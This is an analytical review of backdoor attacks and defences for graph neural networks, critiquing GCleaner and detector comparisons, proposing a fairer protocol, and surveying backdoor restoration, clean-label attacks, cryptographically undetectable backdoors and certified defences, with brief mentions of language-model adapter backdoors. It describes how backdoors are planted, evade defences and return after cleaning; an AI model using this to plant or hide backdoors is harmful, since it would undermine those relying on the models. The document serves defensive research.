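In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare GCleaner with models retrained after screening by ED and XGBD. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy. The figures without a defence come from the paper's main results on the AIDS dataset.

| Attack | No defence | ED, then retraining | XGBD, then retraining | GCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-BA | 95.84% / 97.14% | 26.64% / 90.37% | 17.18% / 89.51% | 6.64% / 95.37% |
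| GTA | 99.02% / 97.33% | 52.04% / 89.64% | 32.28% / 92.33% | 2.04% / 94.64% |
| Exp-BA | 96.76% / 95.14% | 16.81% / 92.12% | 9.26% / 93.35% | 6.81% / 96.12% |
| Motif-BA | 95.91% / 97.85% | 24.08% / 87.36% | 15.32% / 92.94% | 4.08% / 95.36% |

Against every attack, GCleaner has the lowest ASR and the highest accuracy of the three defences. Its lead is largest against GTA and smallest against Exp-BA, where XGBD's ASR is 2.45 points higher.

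The comparison appears to cover only one dataset. The appendix does not name it, but all eight GCleaner figures are identical to those in its main results on AIDS. The table's caption refers to a "different number of clients", which seems to be left over from another paper.

The number of test graphs also seems to be small. On AIDS, GCleaner's ASRs against GTA and Motif-BA are 2.04% and 4.08%, which equal 1/49 and 2/49 after rounding. Five of the AIDS results for other defences in the main table are also multiples of 1/49: 20.41%, 46.94%, 55.10%, 69.39% and 79.59%. A random percentage would match a multiple of 1/49 only about once in 200 times. These rounded figures suggest that the ASR was measured on only 49 graphs. That fits the rest of the setup, because several of the accuracies match a test set of 280 graphs, and about 56 of those would belong to the smaller class, the only class that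 should count towards the ASR.

The paper describes its results as averages over five runs. If each run had tested 49 graphs, the averages would be multiples of 1/245, and only about one in five would also be a multiple of 1/49. The figures that are multiples of 1/49 therefore look more like results from single runs.

With one successful attack in 49, the 95% confidence interval for the ASR runs from about 0.05% to 11%. GCleaner's lead over both detectors against GTA is too large to be due to the small sample. But against Exp-BA, GCleaner and XGBD differ by about one graph, so they are effectively tied.

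### Unequal data and unequal treatment

The detectors and GCleaner had different resources. ED and XGBD could examine the whole training set, and the defender could train a new model. GCleaner had the backdoored model and a clean set taken from the test split, which the paper puts at 3% of the dataset, or 60 molecules. As in the GraphNAD tests, the size of the remaining test set suggests that the clean set was twice that size.

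These trusted graphs could have helped the retrained models too. A defender with 60 trusted molecules could add them to the training set after screening, or use them for a final round of fine-tuning. The paper does not mention either option. It also does not explain which clean graphs were used to set ED's threshold, or report the two detectors' thresholds.

GCleaner may also have had better settings than the detectors. Its 95.37% accuracy against Sub-BA matches the result for the third of seven substitute-trigger sizes that Zhang and colleagues tried against that attack. If they chose this size after seeing the ASRs, they used information that a real defender would not have. A fair test would have allowed the detectors' thresholds to be tuned the same way.

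The most important difference is that GCleaner trains the model to ignore a substitute trigger, whereas with ED and XGBD the defender only deletes the flagged graphs. The table therefore compares unlearning with deletion as much as cleaning with detection. In the Praetorian tests, deletion alone left a high average ASR, but adding unlearning with the same detector brought it close to zero. ED and XGBD might also have done much better if the defender had used the flagged graphs as examples for unlearning, although false alarms would make this riskier.

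Zhang and colleagues call the detection accuracy noteworthy but give no figures, so readers can't check their explanation that a few missed graphs caused the high attack success rates.

Other teams' detection results cannot fill this gap. Downer and colleagues could not run GTA, the attack with the largest differences in the GCleaner comparison. Their random-trigger attacks were weaker, with average ASRs of 63% to 66% in the tests that varied the poisoning rate, compared with 96% for Sub-BA in the GCleaner paper. Their results suggest that stronger attacks are easier to detect.

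The two papers also differ on which detector is better against motif triggers. On AIDS, Downer and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.442 for ED's score and 0.206 for XGBD. XGBD's F1 was lower than the 0.33 that flagging every graph would give if 20% were poisoned. In the GCleaner paper, XGBD did better than ED against Motif-BA and cut the ASR from 96% to 15%. In both papers, XGBD did better than ED against random triggers.

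### The attack success rate without a backdoor

Some triggers work even without a backdoor, so the ASR of a model trained on clean data, measured on the same triggered test graphs, is the floor against which to judge a defence. The GCleaner paper does not report this floor. It could be high on AIDS because the target label is the larger of only two classes, so every mistake on a graph from the smaller class counts as a successful attack.

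After ED screened the GTA-poisoned data, the model trained on the remaining graphs misclassified 10.36% of clean test graphs. The smaller class makes up about 20% of the dataset. If all the errors were on that class, the model would assign about 52% of its graphs to the target label without any trigger, which could account for nearly all of the measured ASR of 52.04%.

This is an extreme case, since some of the mistakes were probably on the larger class. But for the other seven combinations of detector and attack, the same calculation gives a possible error rate higher than the ASR. For example, ordinary mistakes could account for an ASR of up to 38% for XGBD and GTA, where Zhang and colleagues measured 32%. So the table alone cannot show how much of the detectors' ASR comes from residual poison.

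Screening may itself have raised the floor on the attack success rate. Accuracy after ED was 3 to 10 points lower than for the backdoored models. Deleting a few dozen poisoned graphs would not normally lower accuracy that much, so the detectors may have removed many clean graphs as well. If those clean graphs came mainly from the smaller class, the new model would be more likely to assign the target label to any graph, with or without a trigger.

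One way to allow for the floor is to compute the share of the attack's added effect that remains:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{undefended}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Each $A$ is an ASR. A value of 100% means the defence had no effect, and 0% means the trigger works no better than on a model trained without poison. The next table applies this to the GTA results with three hypothetical floors.

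| Floor | ED | XGBD | GCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 33% | 2% |
| 10% | 47% | 25% | −9% |
| 30% | 32% | 3% | −41% |

The ASR was still 32% after XGBD. That would mean XGBD had removed almost the whole effect of the poisoning if the floor were 30%, but only two thirds of it if the floor were zero.

GCleaner's values are negative when the floor is above 2.04%, because cleaning can make a model more resistant than one trained on clean data. Zhang and colleagues describe the substitute trigger as a perturbation that biases the model, and unlearning as making the model robust to it. This robustness is useful to a defender, who cares whether the trigger works, regardless of why. However, it means that a low ASR does not by itself show that GCleaner found and removed the backdoor. Reporting $R$ alongside the ordinary ASR would separate the question of whether the trigger still works from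 the question of whether the backdoor was removed.

### How far baselines move between two papers

The GCleaner and GraphNAD papers have largely the same authors and the same default settings. Both compare their method with three older defences, namely ABL, Prune (which cuts edges between dissimilar nodes) and randomised smoothing (the majority vote over thinned copies of a graph). Both papers use the settings recommended in each defence's original paper.

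The table shows the ASRs for GTA on the three datasets both papers use. Each cell gives the GCleaner paper's figure first, then the GraphNAD paper's.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | Prune | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.02% / 100.00% | 55.10% / 9.88% | 97.18% / 96.09% | 79.59% / 54.94% |
| COLLAB | 83.05% / 92.36% | 32.70% / 2.71% | 35.19% / 10.02% | 45.37% / 99.51% |
| Fingerprint | 100.00% / 99.13% | 10.52% / 44.35% | 37.70% / 99.38% | 67.14% / 59.13% |

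On AIDS, the GCleaner and GraphNAD papers report ASRs for ABL that differ by 45 points, which is more than the 30-point gap between XGBD and GCleaner in the appendix. ABL does worse than XGBD against GTA if we use the GCleaner paper's figure, but it would do much better if we used the GraphNAD paper's figure.

Neither paper consistently reports better defence results. ABL does better in the GraphNAD paper on AIDS and COLLAB, but worse on Fingerprint. On COLLAB, randomised smoothing halves the ASR in one paper but raises it above the undefended level in the other.

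Agreement between the papers can also be misleading. On COLLAB, every baseline figure for Sub-BA and Motif-BA is the same in both papers to two decimal places. The later paper probably reused the earlier results, so these matches do not show that anyone reproduced them. On AIDS, the GraphNAD paper reports the same ASR (9.88%) and accuracy (82.50%) for ABL against both Sub-BA and GTA, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

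The papers share 21 combinations of dataset, attack and baseline, excluding the repeated COLLAB results. For these combinations, the ASR after the defence differs between papers by an average of 27.5 points. The undefended ASRs for the same datasets and attacks differ by only 7 points on average, so differences in attack strength can't explain most of the disagreement.

Differences in how the teams ran the defences are a more likely cause. On AIDS and COLLAB, where ABL had a lower ASR against GTA, accuracy was also lower by 12 and 19 points respectively, which suggests stronger unlearning. Randomised smoothing also depends heavily on whether the defender trains the model on thinned graphs, as the original Twitter experiment showed. If a paper names a baseline without describing these choices, readers can't tell which version it tested.

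### A fairer protocol

A fair comparison should start every defence from the same poisoned dataset, with the same triggers, test graphs and random seeds. The experiment also needs models that separate the possible causes of a high ASR. For one detector and one cleaning method, these would be:

| Model | How to make it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Train on the poisoned data | The strength of the attack |
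| Never poisoned | Train on the original clean data | The ASR floor |
| Perfect deletion | Remove every poisoned graph, then train | The best result that deletion could achieve |
| Screened | Delete the flagged graphs, then train | The result of ordinary filter-and-retrain |
| Screened, with no poison left | Delete the flagged graphs and all missed poison, then train | The effect of the detector's false alarms |
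| Screened with unlearning | Train on unflagged graphs and unlearn the flagged ones | Whether the flags are more useful than deletion suggests |
| Cleaned | Apply the cleaning method to the undefended model | The result of cleaning |
| Screened and cleaned | Apply the cleaning method to the screened model | Whether the two defences help each other |

Perfect deletion is an oracle because it requires knowing every poisoned graph. The Cognac experiments used a different oracle, which was trained with the poisoned data corrected rather than removed.

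The difference in ASR between the screened model and the same model with no poison left measures the harm from poisoned graphs that the detector missed. If the ASR is 52% after screening and 45% after the missed poison is also removed, the missed poison accounts for 7 points. If the ASR falls to 5% instead, the missed poison accounts for 47 points, and Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the detectors' results would be right.

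Every defence should receive the same clean set, even if each uses it differently. ED could use it to set its threshold, GCleaner could use it to find a substitute trigger, and a retrained model could be fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning the undefended model on the same graphs would also be a useful baseline. On AIDS, a researcher could set aside 400 graphs for testing, 60 for the clean set and 40 for choosing settings, leaving 1,500 for training.

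The 40 graphs used to choose settings should not carry the trigger used in the final test. One option is to tune every method against Sub-BA and test it on GTA and Motif-BA, which gives the defender some experience with backdoors but no knowledge of the real trigger. The comparison should also report each detector's recall, false positive rate, ASR and accuracy at several thresholds. Results should likewise cover several values of settings such as GCleaner's substitute size.

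AIDS is too small for a single split to tell good defences apart. With 80 test graphs outside the target class, an ASR of 0% is consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%. Dividing the dataset into five parts and testing on each part once would let all 400 graphs from the smaller class count towards the ASR. Eight successes in 400 would give an ASR of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 3.9%. One success in 49 also gives an ASR of about 2%, but the upper limit is 11%.

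That interval accounts only for variation in the choice of test graphs. Training runs also vary, so the experiment should repeat each split with several seeds and report the spread between runs. Comparing defences graph by graph on the same split would make the test more sensitive, because some triggered graphs are hard for every method and others are easy. The experiment should also report accuracy for each class, since a model can lower its ASR by predicting the target label less often.

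Comparing the eight models in the table across four attacks and five splits would take up to 160 training or cleaning runs per seed. This is feasible for small molecules, but the comparison should also include computing time. A detector that explains all 1,500 training graphs processes 25 times as many graphs as GCleaner, which explains only its 60 clean graphs. GCleaner also takes time to find and unlearn a trigger, while screening adds a full training run. The GCleaner paper describes its overhead as acceptable but reports no times.

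Detectors and cleaning methods should also be tested against the same adaptive attacks. Downer and colleagues designed an attack to hide trigger edges from GNNExplainer, and Zhang and colleagues designed one to stop triggered graphs from looking alike. Each mainly targets one kind of defence. Testing every defence against both would show whether avoiding detection also makes a backdoor harder to clean. Each defence's worst result matters more than its average, because an attacker can choose the more effective attack.

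### How recent evaluations compare

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to test graph detectors and methods for cleaning trained models under the same protocol. Some recent papers on node classification include parts of such a comparison.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* comes closest to a full comparison. It reports precision and recall alongside the attack success rate (ASR), compares deletion with unlearning using the same detector, and tests several adaptive attacks. The ASR is measured on one half of the test graph, excluding nodes that already belong to the target class, and clean accuracy is measured on the other half. Each competing defence is tuned on validation data, without information about the test triggers.

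The paper also reports Praetorian's running time and memory use. On OGB-arxiv, scoring the nodes took 1,560 seconds, selecting suspects took 40 seconds and training the final model took 16 seconds. The first two steps, which make up detection, therefore took about 99% of the total time. Peak memory use was 10.7 GB. The paper gives no times for simpler methods, so a defender can't use it to compare their speed with Praetorian's.

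This evaluation applies every defence only during training, which may put the outlier detector and the method that prunes dissimilar edges at a disadvantage, because both can also filter new inputs. On PubMed, the outlier detector left UGBA with an ASR of 52%, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues had found 0% in the paper that introduced DPGBA. Filtering at test time could explain much of that difference. A fair comparison could report results with and without this filtering, since only some defenders can filter inputs.

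The same results show why methods should be compared on both ASR and accuracy. Against GTA on OGB-arxiv, the outlier detector reduced the ASR from 94% to 0%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. Praetorian also reached 0% ASR and kept accuracy at 66%, so a ranking by ASR alone would place the two methods level.

The paper reports the clean accuracy of models trained without poison but not their ASR, so the ASR floor is missing here too. It reports averages over five runs without confidence intervals. It also leaves out defences for graph classification, so it doesn't show how GCleaner or GraphNAD would compare with a detector.

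*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) presents a defence called SimGuard and treats protecting the model and detecting triggers as separate questions. It tests SimGuard on six node-classification datasets against four attacks. The competing defences include methods that remove suspicious edges or nodes, the robust training method RIGBD, and GNN architectures designed to resist manipulated graphs. This is a wider range than in the GCleaner comparison, but it does not include methods that clean a model after training.

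In node classification, attaching triggers to many test nodes in one network can also distort the ASR, because message passing can carry one trigger's effect to another node. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), which studies networks with several types of nodes and edges, reports that earlier tests measured the ASR inaccurately and changes the procedure to isolate triggers. Comparisons on a shared network should do the same, for instance by testing one node at a time and removing its trigger before the next test. Graph-classification tests avoid this problem because each triggered graph is separate.

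## Checking whether a cleaned model is still backdoored

A defender who has cleaned a downloaded model usually doesn't have a trigger to measure its attack success rate (ASR). They can still run a new search for a trigger, compare accuracy class by class, compare the model with one trained independently, and see how it behaves after further fine-tuning. Any of these checks can reveal a problem, but none can prove that the backdoor is gone.

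### Searching again for a trigger

Testing a cleaned model on GCleaner's own substitute trigger proves little, because the cleaning trained the model to ignore that pattern. A better test is to search for triggers again on the cleaned model, using different starting points and trigger sizes and treating each class in turn as the suspected target. If a small subgraph can still make the model assign most graphs to one class, the backdoor may have survived.

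The subgraph could also be exploiting an ordinary weakness, since optimised triggers can fool models trained on clean data. The defender therefore needs to run the same search on a model they trust. If the search finds a pattern that works on 90% of graphs in the cleaned model, that is a strong sign of a backdoor when the figure for the trusted model is 30%, but no sign of one when it is 85%.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a trigger. Xi and colleagues' GTA attack tailors its trigger to each graph, so a search for one fixed subgraph could miss it. GCleaner's generator avoids part of this problem by producing different nodes for each graph. But it replaces only a chosen number of nodes, and its tests did not include attacks whose trigger is a feature that clean graphs already contain.

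### Accuracy by class and agreement with another model

Comparing accuracy on clean graphs class by class can reveal damage from cleaning, but not whether the backdoor survived, because a backdoor barely affects the model's predictions on those graphs.

A defender can compare the cleaned model with an independently trained model on new inputs. If the cleaned model still has a backdoor, the two should disagree on triggered graphs, but they will also disagree on many clean ones. On a two-class task, two models that are each 95% accurate and make unrelated errors would disagree on 9.5% of graphs. If 10 of 10,000 incoming graphs were triggered, the defender would see about 950 disagreements on clean graphs. They could narrow the search by looking for a subgraph that recurs among the graphs that only the cleaned model puts in a particular class.

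The comparison cannot detect a backdoor if none of the graphs carries the trigger, if the second model was trained on the same poisoned data, or if the trigger is strong enough to fool a clean model. The second model should therefore be trained on data from a different source, not just with a different random seed.

### Backdoors that come back after cleaning

Two studies of image models in 2024 found that a low ASR after cleaning can be misleading. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of the backdoor's internal activity remained. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images in three models. For each layer, the score is

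$$\frac{S_{\text{cleaned}} - S_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S_{\text{clean}}}$$

where each $S$ is a model's similarity to the backdoored model, "cleaned" means after the defence, and "clean" means never poisoned. Averaging over the layers gives 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If the similarities in one layer were 0.9 and 0.3, the score would be 0.86. Cleaned models often had high scores even when their ASR was close to zero, and slightly altered versions of the original trigger could make the backdoor work again.

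A defender usually can't compute this score, because it requires the original trigger and a clean model. The altered triggers are also ambiguous evidence, since small changes to an image can fool clean networks too. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that the first version of their method for restoring backdoors through altered inputs also fooled clean models, so they added a term to prevent that.

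Their main test avoids the ambiguity by comparing how fast models relearn the backdoor. They trained cleaned models a little further on data that included a few triggered images. Models cleaned with any of the practical methods they tested soon had a high ASR again, while the ASR of models that had never been backdoored stayed low after the same training. It also stayed low for models cleaned with the real trigger and correct labels, which shows that more thorough removal is possible when the defender knows the trigger. One of the methods that failed generates its own substitute triggers, much as GCleaner does.

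Min and colleagues argue that the failed methods leave the weights too close to the backdoored model's, so a little training moves them back. Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the cleaned model further away by computing its updates at points between the cleaned and backdoored weights.

Later papers also found that backdoors can return after cleaning, but they propose different remedies. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that PAM resisted backdoor restoration for some attacks but not others, and somewhat reduced clean accuracy. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, removed backdoors almost completely in its tests. For models that handle both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that backdoors returned quickly after pruning-based cleaning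 and more slowly after cleaning with its own method.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (November 2026) reported a case in language-model adapters where cleaning had reduced the ASR to 0%, but one training pass over five poisoned examples returned it to 100%. An adapter that had never been poisoned still had an ASR of 0% after the same training.

No published study appears to have run this test on a cleaned GNN, so nobody knows whether the backdoors that GCleaner and GraphNAD suppress would return as easily as those in image models. The image results are a reason to check, but they may not hold for graphs. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* notes that defences borrowed from image models often work badly on graphs because message passing changes how both attacks and defences behave.

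A researcher could test this by training a cleaned GNN and a never-poisoned GNN on the same few triggered graphs and recording the ASR after each pass. If the cleaned model reached 90% ASR after one pass and the never-poisoned model needed ten, much of the backdoor would still be in the cleaned model's weights. The never-poisoned model is essential because a GNN can sometimes learn a new trigger as fast as its normal task. If both models reached 90% after one pass, the test could not distinguish them.

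A defender without the real trigger would have to use a recovered one, and slow relearning might then mean only that the recovered trigger does not match the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean graphs alone is easier and can reveal a backdoor that returns during ordinary use, but an attack can also work equally well before and after fine-tuning, as GFM-BA does.

Backdoor restoration matters most for models that keep learning from user-submitted graphs. An attacker who needed many poisoned graphs to implant a backdoor might need only a few to restore it after cleaning.

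### A clean-label attack that cleaning methods have not faced

GCleaner and GraphNAD were tested on attacks that change the labels of poisoned graphs. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Ba-Logic, a clean-label attack, and also adapted GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to leave labels unchanged. They found that the adapted attacks were weak because the model's predictions depended little on the trigger. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 42% of the three most important nodes in a prediction for UGBA, and 21% for GTA.

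Ba-Logic adds triggers to target-class training nodes that a clean model is unsure about. It optimises the triggers to influence the prediction more than the node's real neighbours do. Across four node-classification datasets and three architectures, its ASR was between 95% and 100%, while no competing attack exceeded 72%.

The evidence for whole graphs is weaker. Ba-Logic reached an ASR of 92% on MUTAG, but clean accuracy was only 61%, which is lower than the 66% or so that always choosing the larger class would give. For NCI1, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 62% in one table and 80% in another.

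Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against four existing defences and four that they designed to counter it. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the OGB-arxiv citation network.

| Defence | Ba-Logic | UGBA with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Prune | 96.75% | 62.31% |
| RobustGCN | 97.03% | 44.46% |
| GNNGuard | 95.37% | 40.08% |
| RIGBD | 93.23% | 0.19% |
| Explainability regularisation (new) | 80.06% | 44.39% |
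| Gradient masking (new) | 92.36% | 49.87% |
| Collaborative defence (new) | 85.38% | 42.51% |
| Sampling and masking (new) | 81.09% | 40.94% |

GCN-Prune and GNNGuard look for dissimilar neighbours, so Ba-Logic evades them by keeping its trigger nodes similar to their victims. RobustGCN gives noisy features less weight. The new defences are all designed to stop the model from relying too heavily on a few nodes. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing up to three edges from each of the most connected 10% of nodes. The attack success rate stayed at 95% and clean accuracy fell to 56%.

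One proposed explanation for RIGBD's failure is that the poisoned nodes already belong to the target class, so removing the trigger hardly changes their predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because RIGBD reduced the success rate of the clean-label version of UGBA to 0.19%.

The list includes neither GCleaner nor GraphNAD, so it is unknown whether either would remove a Ba-Logic backdoor. A trigger that dominates the prediction might be easier for GCleaner to recover. The attack would also test a trade-off that Zhang and colleagues found in their method, GraphNAD, where raising activations to a higher power suppresses trigger nodes more but risks losing useful features. The explanation-based detectors ED and XGBD were not tested either.

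### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. The proofs cover two settings, and in both a malicious supplier controls training.

The first setting covers any classifier, but the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The supplier adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, so comparing them on more graphs would not help.

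In the second setting, the defender can see all the weights and the training data. One version of the proof covers a network with a single hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the weights $w_i$. A malicious supplier can choose the $g_i$ so that they look random but conceal a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the prediction. Telling these $g_i$ from truly random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar construction works for a one-layer network with ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

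Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it. A defender who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that its weights had not changed.

These proofs do not show that backdoors in practical GNNs are undetectable. The signature construction applies to GNNs in principle, but Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. A molecule of 16 atoms also has little room for a digital signature, which typically takes hundreds of bits. The second construction needs a first layer that stays random, but GNN training usually updates every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable.

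Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training can learn a hidden trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker who relies only on labels therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to reconstruct.

The proof applies only when the defender has examples that carry the trigger, which defenders usually lack. It doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or pass information through specially optimised training inputs. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. Kaneko's experiments used language models.

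### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for certain kinds of task, a defender can remove a backdoor even when detecting it is impossible. Their methods require only the suspect model's outputs.

The simplest case is a task whose true answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the right answer is $2x + 1$, but the supplier has corrupted the model so that it outputs 9 at $x = 0$. The defender queries the model at 2 and 4 instead and gets 5 and 9. The line through those points gives the correct value, 1, at $x = 0$. The supplier can corrupt only a small share of inputs without hurting overall accuracy, so randomly chosen inputs are usually uncorrupted. To handle the occasional corrupted one, the defender repeats the process with new random inputs and takes the median of the estimates.

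The defender picks two random points on a line through the input. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$, the basic method requires the suspect model to be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the right answer on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input features. With 100 features, the model's error on those inputs can be at most $\delta/2{,}000$. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials, where the loss of precision grows quickly with the polynomial's degree.

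They also show how to rebuild a whole model when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Such a function is a sum of terms, each the product of some input bits and a coefficient that is not very small. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender uses the suspect model to find which terms matter, then estimates their coefficients from trusted data. The rebuilt model is essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

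The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled samples, but has to assume that the task has the form the method requires. Nobody has shown that a molecule's activity or an account's honesty is close to a function of that form. The main results also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set, which real graphs are not. Two molecules also have no obvious straight line between them. The 2024 result therefore gives no procedure for cleaning a practical GNN, although the 2022 result does not prove that cleaning one is impossible.

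A malicious supplier can defeat a majority vote over altered copies of an input. The copies stay close to the original, so the supplier can corrupt the whole neighbourhood around a chosen input. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by querying random points that are usually far from that input.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that a prediction will stay the same as long as the attacker's changes remain within a stated limit. The proof does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

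*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPCert, the first certificate for GNNs that covers backdoors. It applies to node classification. The defender sets the share of nodes the attacker may control and the maximum change to each node's features. QPCert then computes whether any allowed change to the training features, together with a change to the test node's features, could alter that node's prediction.

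The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For networks of finite width, the guarantee holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. QPCert also doesn't cover added nodes or edges, so it doesn't apply to subgraph triggers such as those of GTA or UGBA. Changed labels need a separate certificate, which *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) provides. A defender can't simply combine the two certificates, because each assumes that the attacker doesn't change the data the other covers.

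Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, cover changes to edges, nodes and features in both node and graph classification. Their method, PGNNCert, splits the edges of every training graph into $S$ groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. In the version that divides graphs by edges, each edge belongs to only one group, so changing it can affect only one classifier. If the winning class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the prediction is safe as long as the number of changed edges is at most

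$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Adding or deleting a node, or changing its features, counts as changing all its edges.

When 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30, the guarantee covers up to 20 changed edges across the whole training set. A three-node trigger can change three edges in each graph, so the original 80 poisoned AIDS graphs could contain 240 changed edges. The 8 left after screening could still contain 24, which is more than the guarantee covers.

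PGNNCert's guarantee does not cover changed labels. Every training graph contributes a piece with its label to every classifier, so changing one label can affect all the classifiers. The theorem also applies only to test graphs that the attacker has not altered, but a backdoor attack inserts a trigger at test time.

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024) addresses triggers at test time by dividing an incoming graph into parts and taking a vote. Even if the model is backdoored, adding any trigger to a clean graph leaves the prediction unchanged as long as the number of changed nodes plus changed edges is below a limit. This limit differs from graph to graph and is provably the largest possible without further information about the model.

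The same paper sorts triggered graphs into two groups. A "certified non-backdoored" graph is one that the defence provably gives a label other than the target, and a "certified backdoored" graph is one that provably gets past the defence. A researcher who knows the trigger can count both groups, but a defender who doesn't must rely on the limit on trigger size for each incoming graph. That limit protects the defender only if the attacker's trigger is no larger, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's size.
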